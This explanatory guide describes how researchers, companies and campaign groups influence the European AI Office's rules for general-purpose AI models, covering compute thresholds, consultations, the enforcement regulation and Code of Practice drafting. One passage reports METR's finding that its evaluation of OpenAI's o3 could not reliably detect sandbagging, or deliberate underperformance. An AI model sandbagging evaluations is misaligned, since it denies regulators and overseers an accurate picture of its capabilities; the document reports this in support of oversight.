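# How outsiders take part in the European AI Office's work on general-purpose AI rules

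## What the AI Office decides about general-purpose AI

The European AI Office is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive body. It implements the EU's law on artificial intelligence, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, known as the AI Act. Most of the Act's articles concern AI systems that companies and public bodies use for a particular purpose, such as sorting job applications or scoring credit, and national authorities police most of those systems. One chapter concerns the large models that other companies build their products on, such as the language models behind chatbots and coding assistants. The Commission has sole authority over these models, and since 2 August 2026 it has been able to investigate their makers, order changes and impose fines.

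The chapter is short, and much of it depends on phrases that a lawyer or an engineer could read in several ways. For example, a company must publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of its training data and test its most capable models with tools "reflecting the state of the art". It is mostly the AI Office that decides what such phrases mean for an actual model. Its officials write guidelines and templates, oversee a code of practice and prepare decisions in individual cases. They do not have all the knowledge this takes, which is one reason researchers, companies and campaign groups can take part in the work.

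### Models, providers and systemic risk

*Article 3*, the European Commission's page of legal definitions, defines a general-purpose AI model as one that displays "significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can go into many different systems or applications. The definition excludes models that a developer uses only for research or prototyping before putting them on the market.

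That wording contains no number, but the Commission supplied one in guidelines of July 2025. It presumes that a model is general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps on a computer, abbreviated FLOP) and if it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. Engineers can check a figure like this, but the European Commission's *General FAQ* on the guidelines treats it as only an indication, so a model above it may be too narrow to count and one below it may be general enough.

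The guidelines also use a broad definition of when a model reaches the market. Offering a model for download counts, as does offering access through an API, an interface that lets other software use the model. A model that its maker never offers to anyone can also count if the maker uses it for internal processes that are essential to a product or service for others, or that affect people's rights in the EU.

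A provider is the company or body that develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name, whether or not it charges for it. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that Article 2 of the Act still covers providers based outside the EU. A downstream provider builds an AI system on a general-purpose AI model. A typical example is a firm that sells a legal research assistant running on another company's language model. Adapting the model does not usually make such a firm a provider of the model itself. On the Commission's reading, the firm becomes one only if the adaptation uses more than a third of the original training compute, and even then it has to document only what it changed.

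The Act imposes extra duties for models that pose systemic risk. A risk is systemic if it meets three conditions. It must be specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, either through the model's reach or through harm to health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. And it must be able to spread at scale through the products that depend on the model. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) gives examples: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control over AI, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights.

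Models are judged relative to their rivals, so a model whose abilities stay the same should in principle leave the category as its rivals improve. The test used in practice is cruder, because the law presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has high-impact capabilities. This threshold is a hundred times the 10²³ figure and stays fixed until the Commission changes it.

A provider whose model crosses the threshold, or that learns that it will, must notify the Commission within two weeks. In the notification, it may argue that the model is less capable than crossing the threshold would suggest. If the Commission accepts the argument, the extra duties end when the provider hears of the decision. If the Commission rejects it, the duties apply from the moment the model crossed the threshold. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or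 after a qualified alert, a formal warning from the Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts. Designation is among the Office's most important decisions for a provider, and it depends on technical evidence about how the model's capabilities compare with those of the best other models.

### What providers have to do

Every provider has four duties under Article 53, whose current wording is on the European Commission's *Article 53* page. It must keep technical documentation of the model, including its training, testing and evaluation results, and give it to the AI Office on request. It must give downstream providers enough information to understand what the model can and cannot do. It must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and it must publish a summary of the content it used to train the model. Article 54 also requires a provider from outside the EU to appoint a representative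 in the EU.

Article 55 (full text on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* page) adds four duties for providers of models with systemic risk. They must evaluate the model, including through adversarial testing, or deliberate attempts to make it misbehave. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level, report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack. Serious incidents include deaths, serious harm to health, lasting disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental-rights law, and serious damage to property or the environment.

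Open-source providers are exempt from producing the two sets of documentation and appointing a representative if they license the model freely and publish its weights (the numbers it learned in training), its architecture and information on its use. The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk. Providers of any model that was on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

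None of these articles sets out a method for complying. A provider can show that it complies by following the Code of Practice, a voluntary document published in July 2025. Once a harmonised standard exists (a technical standard that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request), a provider that follows it is legally presumed to comply with the obligations it covers. A provider can also use other methods if it persuades the Commission that they are adequate. In each case, the practical content of the law comes from a text or judgement outside the Act, which is where outsiders have most room to influence it.

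### An office inside the Commission

The AI Office is part of the European Commission, not a separate agency like the European Medicines Agency. Article 3 of the AI Act defines it as a "function" of the Commission, under a Commission decision of 24 January 2024, and references to the Office "shall be construed as references to the Commission". The Office's officials do the analysis and drafting, but the Commission formally issues any guideline, designation or fine. A provider that wants to overturn a decision goes to the Court of Justice of the European Union.

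At the Office, outsiders therefore deal with civil servants whose superiors are also responsible for trade, industry and relations with Washington. Campaigners plainly know this. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that researchers and civil-society groups wrote to the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, and its executive vice-president, Henna Virkkunen, asking for firm use of the new powers. In the same weeks, the US president was threatening the EU over a fine on Google under a different digital law.

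The European Commission's *European AI Office* page lists six units: Excellence in AI and Robotics, Regulation and Compliance, AI Safety, AI Innovation and Policy Coordination, AI for Societal Good, and AI in Health and Life Science. Two of them handle general-purpose AI models. Regulation and Compliance contributes to investigations and sanctions, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU's AI office to employ more than 140* (2024). AI Safety identifies the systemic risks of very capable models and works on ways to test for them. Together, these two units had about half of the Office's 145 staff in July 2026. Technical researchers will mostly meet people from AI Safety, and company lawyers will mostly meet people from Regulation and Compliance. The Office also has an adviser for international affairs and one for science. The scientific adviser, Alessandro Abate, is a computer scientist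 at the University of Oxford who supports the work on testing and evaluating models.

The European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a package of amendments to the AI Act, expanded the Office's remit in July 2026. The Office now has exclusive authority over an AI system, as well as the model beneath it, when the same company or corporate group developed both, such as a chatbot that a laboratory builds on its own language model. Exceptions for these systems include regulated products, critical infrastructure, law enforcement, border control, finance and the courts. The Office also supervises AI systems that form part of a very large online platform or search engine. A national authority that suspects a breach in a system the Office supervises can ask the Office to investigate, and the Office then has four months to say whether it will act.

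The amendment that matters for codes of practice changes a single paragraph of Article 56. The *Article 56* page on artificialintelligenceact.eu shows both versions side by side. Under the original wording, the AI Office and the AI Board, on which the member states sit, jointly assessed whether a code was adequate. The Commission could then approve the code by a binding act and give it "general validity" throughout the EU. Under the new wording, the Commission makes the assessment itself and must take "utmost account" of the Board's opinion, so member states now advise on the decision rather than share in it. The sentence on general validity has been removed.

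The main dates so far are these:

- **1 August 2024.** The AI Act enters into force.
- **2 August 2025.** The duties of providers begin to apply, a few weeks after the Commission published the Code of Practice (10 July) and its guidelines for model providers (18 July). The Commission cannot yet enforce them.
- **27 July 2026.** The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force.
- **2 August 2026.** The Commission's enforcement powers over model providers begin. Its first formal requests for information went out on 24 August, as Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, reported.

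### The texts, from the most binding to the least

Someone who wants to change a rule needs to know which document contains it, because that determines how the rule can be changed. For example, the 10²⁵ compute threshold for systemic risk is in the Act, so changing it requires a binding legal instrument, while the 10²³ compute figure is in guidelines, which the Commission can rewrite at any time.

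The Act is the hardest to change, because the Commission must propose an amendment and both the European Parliament and the Council, where national ministers sit, must agree to it. The Omnibus is the only example. The Commission proposed it in November 2025, and negotiators reached a deal on 7 May 2026. Parliament adopted the text on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions (European Parliament, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026), and the Council adopted it on 29 June. The Omnibus changed only one paragraph of the chapter on general-purpose AI models and left Articles 53 to 55 unchanged. Seeking an amendment is almost always the wrong way to raise a point about how to evaluate a model.

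The Commission can also adopt two kinds of binding law by itself, under supervision. Through a delegated act, it can change the 10²⁵ threshold, amend the annexes that list what a provider's documentation must contain, or set methods for measuring a model's compute and energy use. Parliament or the Council can block a delegated act within three months, and either can extend that period by another three. An implementing act fills in procedures that the AI Act leaves open, and a committee of national representatives votes on the draft. If the Commission found the Code of Practice inadequate, it could use an implementing act to impose common rules on all providers. Revising either kind of act requires repeating the same procedure, which is slower than editing a guideline but much faster than amending the AI Act.

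Harmonised standards are hard to rank. They are voluntary, but a provider that follows them is presumed to comply, which is stronger protection than the Code offers. Under the Act, providers can rely on the Code to show compliance only until a harmonised standard is published. The standards bodies revise these standards through their own committees.

Guidelines state how the Commission interprets the law. They do not bind the courts, and only the Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation. Until it does, the Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines, so a provider that disagrees with one must be ready to go to court. The Commission took comments from the public and member states before it issued the 2025 guidelines, but it can replace them without a vote in Parliament or the Council. Only the guidelines contain the rule that a company modifying a model becomes a provider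 when the modification uses a third of the compute used to train the original, so a researcher with good evidence that a third is the wrong fraction would need to persuade Commission officials rather than legislators.

It is debatable whether the Code of Practice belongs above or below the guidelines. It is voluntary, and a signatory may withdraw at any time. But the Act gives signing a definite legal use, and the Code also affects companies that never signed. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on the Code, non-signatories must explain how their own measures satisfy the law, for instance by comparing them with the Code's, and can expect more requests for information and for access to their models. Article 56 of the Act also gives some participants a stronger role than others in writing codes. The AI Office may invite providers and national authorities "to participate in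 the drawing-up" of codes, while civil society, academia, downstream providers and independent experts "may support the process".

The AI Office has promised to review the Code at least every two years, so the first review is due by July 2027. Revising the text is fairly easy, but getting providers to sign up to the changes is harder, because each signatory decides afresh whether to sign the new version. Anyone proposing a tougher commitment has to consider that providers can refuse to sign if they find it too strict.

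Some of the AI Office's templates are more binding than its guidelines. Article 53 requires providers to use the Office's template for their public summary of training content, so whoever influences the template influences what the public learns. The Office can redraft a template without a legislative procedure, and it has asked for comments on at least one. In November 2026 it opened for comment a draft form for assessing the effects of high-risk systems on fundamental rights. According to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, feedback would be open until 15 January 2027, and the organisations concerned could volunteer to test the form.

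Reports of expert workshops rank lowest. They are not binding, no institution has to adopt them, and a later workshop can reach a different view. Their value depends on whether an official uses a definition or test method from one in a higher-ranking text.

### Four kinds of engagement

Outsiders engage with the Office in four ways, which they often confuse. Giving an opinion means telling the Commission what a text ought to contain, as when a trade association asks for a higher compute threshold or a charity asks for a lower one. Giving evidence means supplying facts or methods that officials lack, such as measurements showing that a cheap round of extra training removes a model's safeguards. Taking part in drafting means working on the wording over several versions, alongside the people who will settle it. Triggering or aiding enforcement means giving the Office information or technical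 help that bears on a particular company's compliance.

One submission can belong to two of these at once, as when a consultation reply contains new test results. It still helps to distinguish them, because officials can use them for different things. Officials may consider many opinions and follow none. A reproducible measurement is harder to dismiss, though it may not address a question the Office is working on at the time. Information about a suspected breach can lead to an investigation, but the Office treats what it receives through its reporting tools as confidential, so the sender may never learn the outcome.

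The channels below run roughly in that order, from opinion to enforcement.

| Channel | Who may use it | What it can affect | Is the input published? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written consultations | Anyone, unless the call is limited to certain groups | Guidelines, templates, draft implementing acts | Depends on the consultation |
| Advisory Forum | Appointed members from industry, civil society and academia | The Commission's application of the AI Act as a whole | In summary |
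| Expert workshops | Experts whom the AI Office invites or selects | The technical thinking behind later texts | Sometimes, in a workshop report |
| Contracts and commissioned studies | Organisations that win a tender | Evaluation tools and the Office's evidence | Depends on the contract |
| Scientific Panel | Its 60 appointed experts | Classification and evaluation of models; qualified alerts | Depends on the document |
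| Drafting of the Code of Practice | Providers and national authorities by invitation; others in support | The Code | Drafts yes, individual comments mostly no |
| Technical standards | Experts who join through standards bodies | Harmonised standards | The finished standard, not the comments |
| Jobs at the AI Office | Applicants who meet the recruitment rules | The Office's own drafts and case work | No |
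| Downstream provider channel | Downstream providers | Enforcement against providers of models | No, confidential |
| Complaint Tool | Any person or organisation | Enforcement against providers of AI systems that the Office supervises | No, confidential |
| Whistleblower Tool | People who work with a provider | Enforcement concerning models and systems | No, confidential |

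## Written consultations

The Commission collects written comments on general-purpose AI in three forms, which differ mainly in what respondents are given to comment on. In an open questionnaire, they answer questions before officials have drafted anything. In a consultation on guidelines, they comment on a working paper that sets out the AI Office's provisional view. In feedback on a draft implementing act, they comment on the legal text itself, usually shortly before the Commission adopts it. These comments can be very precise, but by then officials have settled most of the design.

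The European Commission's *'Better regulation' toolbox 2023* (2023), a manual for its own officials, sets out the general rules for consultations. The Commission need not answer respondents individually, but it must give them a collective account of what it received and how it used it. How detailed that account is depends on the form of consultation.

### The questionnaire of 2024

The AI Office opened a questionnaire on general-purpose AI models at the end of July 2024, before drafting of the Code of Practice began. It collected the answers through EUSurvey, the Commission's online survey tool. The European AI Office's background paper, *Future-Proof AI Act*, invited everyone with relevant expertise to respond, including campaign groups, rightsholders, academics, companies and public authorities.

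The questionnaire was in English and had three parts: transparency and copyright, models with systemic risk, and how to review and monitor the Code. Respondents could answer only the parts they knew about and attach one document, so a laboratory that tests models for dangerous capabilities could skip the questions on copyright. The Office promised to base the first draft of the Code on the answers and to use them for the template on training content. Participants in the drafting later commented separately, in writing, on each version of the Code.

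Respondents originally had six weeks, until 10 September, to complete the questionnaire, but the Office extended the deadline to 18 September. It received almost 430 submissions, according to the European Commission's *The kick-off Plenary for the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024). The Office presented initial results on 30 September, which gave it twelve days to tabulate the answers, hardly enough time to study several hundred submissions.

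The Office promised to publish a summary of the aggregated results, without quoting anyone. It told respondents only that it might publish their individual contributions. In January 2025 Robert Gorwa, a researcher at the WZB Berlin Social Science Center, asked for all of them under the EU's law on access to documents, in a request titled *Consultation on 'Trustworthy General-Purpose AI'*. The Commission extended its deadline of 15 working days to 19 February, then missed the new deadline. Gorwa eventually narrowed the request to 22 documents from model providers and pointed out that every respondent had accepted possible publication. After two more reminders, the Commission sent one message with 5 attachments and another with 14.

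The Commission has been more open about other parts of the AI Act. After consulting on prohibited practices and the definition of an AI system, it published a report covering the responses to all 88 questions. According to Malta's data protection authority, the IDPC, industry sent 47.2% of the nearly 400 replies and citizens sent 5.74%. These percentages show who took part, but an outsider needs the submissions themselves to see whose arguments prevailed. Some respondents to the 2024 questionnaire put their answers online, including the copyright-reform association COMMUNIA, in *Multi-stakeholder consultation future-proof AI Act*.

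### The guidelines consultation of 2025

On 22 April 2025 the AI Office asked for comments on its planned guidelines for model providers. Its *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission Guidelines* (2025) combined a working paper with a link to an online survey, which stayed open until noon on 22 May. The paper gave provisional answers to questions the Act leaves open, such as what counts as a general-purpose AI model, when a company that modifies a model becomes its provider, and how to estimate training compute. Respondents could therefore object to a particular number or example.

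The 2025 survey was called a "targeted" consultation, which is misleading because it was open to all stakeholders with relevant expertise. The Commission's manual defines a targeted consultation as one that addresses specific, well-defined groups, and in the restricted version only invited people may answer. Campaigners still have good reason to distrust the label. In an open letter of June 2026, the digital-rights group epicenter.works (2026) complained that the Commission increasingly relies on targeted formats and often uses the term to mean that it will hear only selected business groups. The letter's main example is the "reality check", a newer format to which the Commission mostly invites companies. The 2025 survey was open more widely, so the rules on who may answer are a better guide to a consultation than its name.

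A targeted consultation also has weaker publication rules. The directorate in charge has to publish either the contributions or a narrative of them, and readers cannot check one respondent's argument against the final text from a narrative. The normal twelve weeks for public questionnaires do not apply either. The 2025 survey lasted a month. A later consultation on general-purpose AI covered technical protocols that rightsholders can use to refuse text and data mining. It ran over Christmas, from 1 December 2025 to 9 January 2026, as the law-firm blog Inside Privacy reported in *European Commission launches consultations on the EU AI Act's copyright provisions*.

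The Commission is changing its general consultation practice. In *A Simpler, Clearer and Better Enforced EU Rulebook* (2026), it undertook to avoid the main holiday periods where possible and to notify respondents automatically when a summary of the responses appears. It will also try to consult the public only once on each initiative, and it may shorten the twelve-week consultation period by up to six weeks if it runs other consultations on the same subject. A small research group that misses the one questionnaire may then have to wait for the draft text before it can comment.

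### From 10²² to 10²³ FLOP

The Commission published the guidelines on 18 July 2025, eight weeks after the survey closed. They set the compute threshold for counting as a general-purpose AI model at 10²³ FLOP, ten times the figure in the working paper.

The lower figure came from a recital of the AI Act, one of the explanatory paragraphs at its start. The recital describes models with at least a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), trained on "a large amount of data", as general enough to count. Nobody had defined "a large amount", and the European AI Office proposed measuring training compute instead, because compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters multiplied by the number of training examples. It considered benchmarks too immature and wanted a test that a small company could apply easily. It wrote that models with a billion parameters typically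 take about 10²² FLOP to train.

A common approximation makes the difference concrete. Training a language model takes about six operations per parameter for each token, a word or piece of a word, in the training text:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

For a model with a billion parameters, 10²² FLOP corresponds to about 1.7 trillion tokens and 10²³ FLOP to about 17 trillion. Moving from the first threshold to the second therefore implies a very different view of how much data is "large" or how big a typical model is.

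The law firm Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) compares the working paper with the final guidelines point by point and shows that the legal effect of the threshold also changed. Under the working paper, a model above the threshold that could generate text or images was presumed to be general-purpose unless there was evidence to the contrary. The final guidelines do not mention presumptions, and meeting the new test is only "an indicative criterion". They also cover image models only if they turn text into images. A large model that only sharpened images would have met the working paper's presumption, and its maker would have had to rebut it, but such a model does not meet the new criterion.

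Another change helped the large developers more. The Office had proposed to treat a developer's own later modifications as a new model if they used more than about 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, a third of the threshold. Every new model needs its own documentation and public summary of training content. The final guidelines instead treat anything the original developer does to a model after the main training run as part of the same model. They kept the one-third rule for other companies that modify a model.

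The example models in the guidelines provide a technical reason for the higher threshold. PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* reports that the guidelines list eight, with 600 million to 3.8 billion parameters, which took between 7.5 × 10²² and 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP to train. All eight took more than seven times the compute set as the threshold in the working paper. If they are typical, the Office's first estimate for small models was about ten times too low.

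The record does not show who noticed the problem with the original threshold. A respondent with training logs could have pointed it out, but so could an official reading published model descriptions. The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service, was supplying evidence for the guidelines, and the AI Board also gave input. Technological progress is unlikely to explain the increase. The Office had warned that the threshold would probably change as technology develops, but the technology did not change tenfold between April and July. The Office either corrected an estimate or decided to cover fewer models, and it may have done both, since a higher threshold also spares smaller developers the paperwork. The research group Epoch AI had still identified at least 201 models above the new threshold and another 126 possibly above it, according to The Stack's *Not sure if you've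 developed a general purpose AI model or not*.

Dated evidence could show whether the consultation caused the compute threshold to change from 10²² to 10²³. It probably did if several respondents sent compute figures for small models in May while the Office's internal draft still had 10²². If the Joint Research Centre had already recommended 10²³ in early May, the responses only supported a change already under way.

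### Feedback on the enforcement regulation

Firmer rules apply to draft implementing acts. The European Commission posts the draft on its *Have Your Say* portal, where anyone can comment for four weeks. The portal publishes all comments, anonymously if the commenter prefers, and lists upcoming drafts in advance so that people can prepare. Officials may skip this step for some acts, such as urgent or confidential ones, but not just because a text is very technical. After the four weeks, they must explain to the committee of national representatives how they took the feedback into account, and the explanation goes into the public summary record of the meeting. The committee votes only after the public has seen the draft.

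The draft regulation on enforcement against model providers was open for comment from 12 March to 9 April 2026. It set out how the Commission would evaluate models and conduct proceedings that can end in a fine. The portal showed five comments by the day after publication, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* (2026). Respondents read the draft differently, as two submissions from April show.

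CCIA Europe (2026), a trade association of computer, communications and internet companies, wanted stronger rights of defence and narrower powers for the Commission. It objected above all to interim measures, which are emergency orders that can keep a model off the market before the Commission has formally opened proceedings. It argued that an implementing regulation cannot create powers that are not in the Act, and that the Act allows such orders only against AI systems, not models.

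The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, welcomed the same power. Its submission, *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings* (Uuk, 2026), backed five parts of the draft and made seven recommendations. The submission is a useful model for researchers because it supports a legal point with technical evidence. To defend the Commission's access to model weights and infrastructure, it cited the testing organisation METR, which had reported that its own evaluation of OpenAI's o3 model could not reliably detect sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. To support stricter rules on experts' independence, it cited the EU's medicines and food safety agencies, which look at experts' industry employment over the previous three and five years respectively.

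The European Commission adopted *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* on 20 July 2026. It took effect on 10 August, eight days after the enforcement powers began. The table compares the draft with the adopted text.

| Subject | Draft, March 2026 | Request | Adopted text, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider's time to answer preliminary findings | At least 14 days | CCIA Europe: four weeks, or up to two months in complex cases | At least 21 days |
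| Objections to an independent expert | No procedure | CCIA Europe: a formal right to object | Providers may submit reasoned observations |
| Experts' interests | No declaration | Uuk: public declarations covering three years | A declaration of interest |
| Experts who lose their independence | No rule on dismissal | Uuk: the Commission must end the appointment | The Commission may end it |
| Live data through an API | The Commission defines the method | CCIA Europe: delete, or consult the provider | The Commission may first invite the provider's proposals |
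| Reopening a closed case | "At any time" | CCIA Europe: only on significant new evidence | "At any time" gone, but the list of grounds is still open-ended |
| Interim measures | Before proceedings open | CCIA Europe: delete. Uuk: allow them after opening too | No change |
| Length of the provider's reply | 50 pages | CCIA Europe: allow exceptions | No change |
| Complainant's identity | No specific protection | Uuk: confidential by default | No change |
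| Results of evaluations | No duty to publish | Uuk: publish redacted summaries | No change |

Some changes were even smaller. The draft let the Commission order a provider to "disable and remove" logs of the Commission's access to a model, but the final text lets it order the provider only to "disable" them. The final text also requires the Commission to state a time limit when it requests access, as CCIA Europe had asked. The Commission can still demand the same access as the provider's own employees.

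### Which changes the comments caused

The July regulation differs noticeably from the March draft, but consultation respondents may not have caused the changes, because other people also read the draft. *Enforcement of AI models' rules in preparation by EU Commission* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that national officials were due to discuss the procedures on 15 December 2025, three months before the public saw a text. The committee of national representatives then gave its opinion on the final version. A government or the Commission's own lawyers could have asked for the longer deadline.

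The wording of the adopted text offers the best clues to which comments influenced it. CCIA Europe complained that providers could not suggest a safer way to send live data, and the Commission added a sentence that lets it invite such suggestions. The point is so narrow that the change most likely came from an industry comment, though not necessarily this one. CCIA Europe also criticised the draft for ignoring Article 78(2) of the AI Act, on the secure handling of information, and the adopted text applies that paragraph to independent experts. Uuk remarked that the Commission's rules for the Scientific Panel already require members to declare their interests, and the new duty for experts refers to the same article of those rules.

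The last two matches are weaker evidence than they look, because a lawyer checking the draft against existing EU law would have found both provisions without help. The 21-day period is weaker evidence still. It may be a compromise, since it is halfway between the draft's 14 days and the 28 that CCIA Europe asked for, but it is also exactly three weeks, and officials could have chosen it for other reasons.

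There should be better evidence of whether comments changed the draft. The first document to check is the Commission's explanation to the committee, which should be in the public record of the meeting. Versions of the draft from before and after 9 April would show whether a change predates the comments. The portal has the complete set of comments, so a researcher can see how many respondents asked for the same thing. If only one respondent and no government raised a point, and it entered the text after the deadline, it would be hard to deny that the comment caused the change. These checks don't work for the 2024 questionnaire, because there was no draft to compare with the result.

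Comparing drafts also misses comments that prevented a change. CCIA Europe wanted to delete interim measures and complainants' right to a say before the Commission closes a case they started. The Future of Life Institute defended both, and both stayed in the text. Readers cannot tell from the text whether officials needed that support to resist the industry or never considered giving way.

The Commission accepted procedural requests from the industry and the nonprofit when they required it to give up little, but it kept its important powers over providers. Uuk had also proposed letting civil society groups and independent researchers submit evidence during a case, and the regulation contains no mechanism for this. The reasons for this pattern are less clear than the pattern itself. Some requests may have been beyond what an implementing act can do. Uuk wanted the act to set out the grounds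 and maximum amounts for periodic penalty payments, which are fines that accumulate until a provider complies. In the EU's two main laws on digital platforms, those rules are in the legislation itself, so CCIA Europe's argument about the limits of implementing acts would apply here too.

### The later draft on AI systems

The Digital Omnibus gave the Commission more authority over AI systems, and the Commission has since drafted a separate regulation on how it will enforce the rules against them. The Future of Life Institute's *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings* (2026), dated 19 November, is organised like its April submission. Uuk and a co-author, Eliška Andrš, first support the safeguards for access to the case file and the rules on limitation periods (the time after which the Commission can no longer impose or collect a fine). They then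 ask for better protection for third parties who give the Commission information, and for equal treatment when time limits are set.

The request to protect third parties raises a point that the Commission did not accept in July. Uuk had argued in April that a company building on someone else's model may be afraid to complain, because the provider could raise prices or cut off access. The Commission can treat the two regulations differently, but it will have to explain to the national representatives what it did with the feedback. If the adopted text includes the protection, the record of the meeting with those representatives will be the place to look for the reason.

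## How the Code of Practice was drafted

Thirteen independent experts wrote the Code of Practice between autumn 2024 and July 2025, whereas the Commission's own officials write the texts for its consultations. Around a thousand people could comment on the drafts and question the experts at meetings. The AI Office organised the work and then assessed the Code together with the AI Board.

### What Article 56 allows

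Article 56 of the AI Act requires the AI Office to encourage and facilitate codes of practice. The Office may invite model providers and national authorities to help draw them up, while others, such as civil society and academics, may only support the process. Neither group has a right to join. The European Commission's *Recital 116* page likewise says only that the Office "could, where appropriate," consult civil society. For the first Code, the Office admitted both groups to the same plenary and held extra workshops for providers.

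The article also set a timetable, reproduced on the website euaiact.com, that required the Code to be ready by 2 May 2025. If it was not finished by 2 August 2025, or if the Office found it inadequate, the Commission could impose common rules through an implementing act. Providers could refuse to sign a code but could not opt out of an implementing act, so they had a reason to stay in the talks even when they disliked a draft.

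When a company uses the Code to show that it complies with the Act, the Commission mainly checks whether the company keeps its commitments under the Code. This is easier for both sides than working out whether the company's own method satisfies the law. A company can sign only some chapters, but it loses this benefit for the chapters it leaves out.

Unlike following a harmonised standard, signing the code does not create a presumption of conformity. The Council of the EU's published text of the Digital Omnibus (2026) states this, and gives codes' limited legal effect as the reason the Commission no longer needs to approve them by a binding act. The Commission can still question a signatory, and one that breaks its commitments loses its simplest proof of compliance.

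### Who could join

The European AI Office's *Call for Expression of Interest* was open from 30 July to 25 August 2024. Applicants had less than four weeks, during the summer holidays, to gather evidence that they qualified. The evidence they needed depended on the type of applicant.

| Applicant | Required link to the EU | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Providers of general-purpose AI models | Existing or planned operations | A self-assessment against the Act's definitions |
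| Downstream providers and industry associations | Existing or planned operations | A legitimate interest in the Code |
| Academics, independent experts and expert organisations | None | Expertise in at least one working group's subject |
| Civil society, rightsholders' groups and other organisations | An establishment or physical presence | A legitimate interest, and proof that they represent a group the Code affects |

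Every organisation also needed an entry in the Transparency Register, the EU's public list of bodies that try to influence its policies. A provider with no model on the EU market could qualify based on planned operations there if it had released a model elsewhere and had taken real steps towards setting up an EU office or appointing a representative.

These rules made it easier for experts to take part than for advocacy groups. A laboratory in California that tests models for dangerous capabilities could apply based on its publications, without an office in Europe. Campaign groups needed a European office and had to show whom they represented. The Office justified this by the Act's purpose of regulating the EU's internal market, and advised organisations that did not represent a wider group to work through one that did. Academics and independent experts joined as individuals and did not speak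 for their employers.

Nearly 1,000 people attended the online opening plenary on 30 September 2024. The Office admitted only those who had signed up by the August deadline and met the criteria. Model providers made up about 4% of the participants, according to Yann Padova and Sebastian Thess, lawyers writing for IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. They considered this share too small, given that the Act assigns providers the larger role.

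Sources differ on the number of participants. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025) gives over 1,000. Gil Gasiola's *Delayed, Yet Full of Promise* (2025) gives more than 1,400, as does the AI Office's closing message to participants, which CEPIC, an association of picture agencies, put online. The higher figure may include people who joined after the opening plenary or attended only special workshops.

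### The chairs and their working groups

The same call invited academics and other independent experts to volunteer to write the Code. The Office chose among them for their expertise, their ability to run such a process, and their independence. Candidates had to declare their interests, and anyone with a financial interest that could affect their impartiality was ineligible. According to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the Office also wanted a mix of genders and regions.

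The Office announced the 13 chairs and vice-chairs on the day of the opening plenary. *European Commission appoints 13 experts to draft AI Code* (Kroet, 2024) reported that they came from the EU, the United States and Canada. The chairs and vice-chairs who presented the third draft were Nuria Oliver, Alexander Peukert, Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio, Marietje Schaake, Rishi Bommasani, Céline Castets-Renard, Marta Ziosi, Daniel Privitera, Nitarshan Rajkumar, Alexander Zacherl, Markus Anderljung and Anka Reuel. Bengio is one of the best-known researchers in machine learning, and Schaake is a former member of the European Parliament.

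They divided the work among four groups:

- **Working Group 1** covered transparency and copyright, including the documentation that providers give to the AI Office and to downstream providers.
- **Working Group 2** covered the identification and assessment of systemic risks, including model evaluations and adversarial testing.
- **Working Group 3** covered technical measures to reduce those risks, including cybersecurity.
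- **Working Group 4** covered risk management inside the company, including the reporting of serious incidents.

Participants could join as many groups as they liked if they followed the meetings and contributed. For example, a specialist in securing model weights would have chosen Working Group 3, and one in incident reporting Working Group 4. Working Group 1 met separately on its two subjects, so each round had five meetings.

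The chairs moderated the discussions, combined the comments and wrote each new draft. Under the call, participants were to look for common ground but had no vote on the wording. The chairs were to reflect the submissions as far as possible and also produce a code that implemented the law convincingly. When these aims conflicted or submissions contradicted one another, the chairs had to use their own judgement.

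They did this without pay, as did the participants. The call had asked them to be available for weekly work, with more intensive periods, from September 2024 to April 2025, but they finished in July 2025.

The AI Office itself influenced the drafting. It proposed the list of systemic risks from which Working Group 2 started, and it could hire a contractor for administrative tasks such as "consolidating inputs". Padova and Thess objected in advance to consultants screening comments or drawing conclusions from them. The worry is reasonable, because whoever condenses several hundred submissions into a summary affects what the chairs notice. Researchers who wanted a technical point to reach the chairs had good reason to state it briefly and put it first.

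### Three drafts and a final text

The chairs published three drafts for comment. They reorganised the Code each time, so participants could not always find a measure in the same place as in the previous version.

| Version | Published | Working group meetings | Written comments | Structure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First draft | 14 November 2024 | Week of 18 November | About two weeks; 354 submissions | Goals, measures and sub-measures |
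| Second draft | 19 December 2024 | 13 to 17 January 2025 | Until 15 January; 336 submissions | Objectives, commitments and measures |
| Third draft | 11 March 2025 | Week of 17 March | Until 30 March | 18 commitments, with measures under each |
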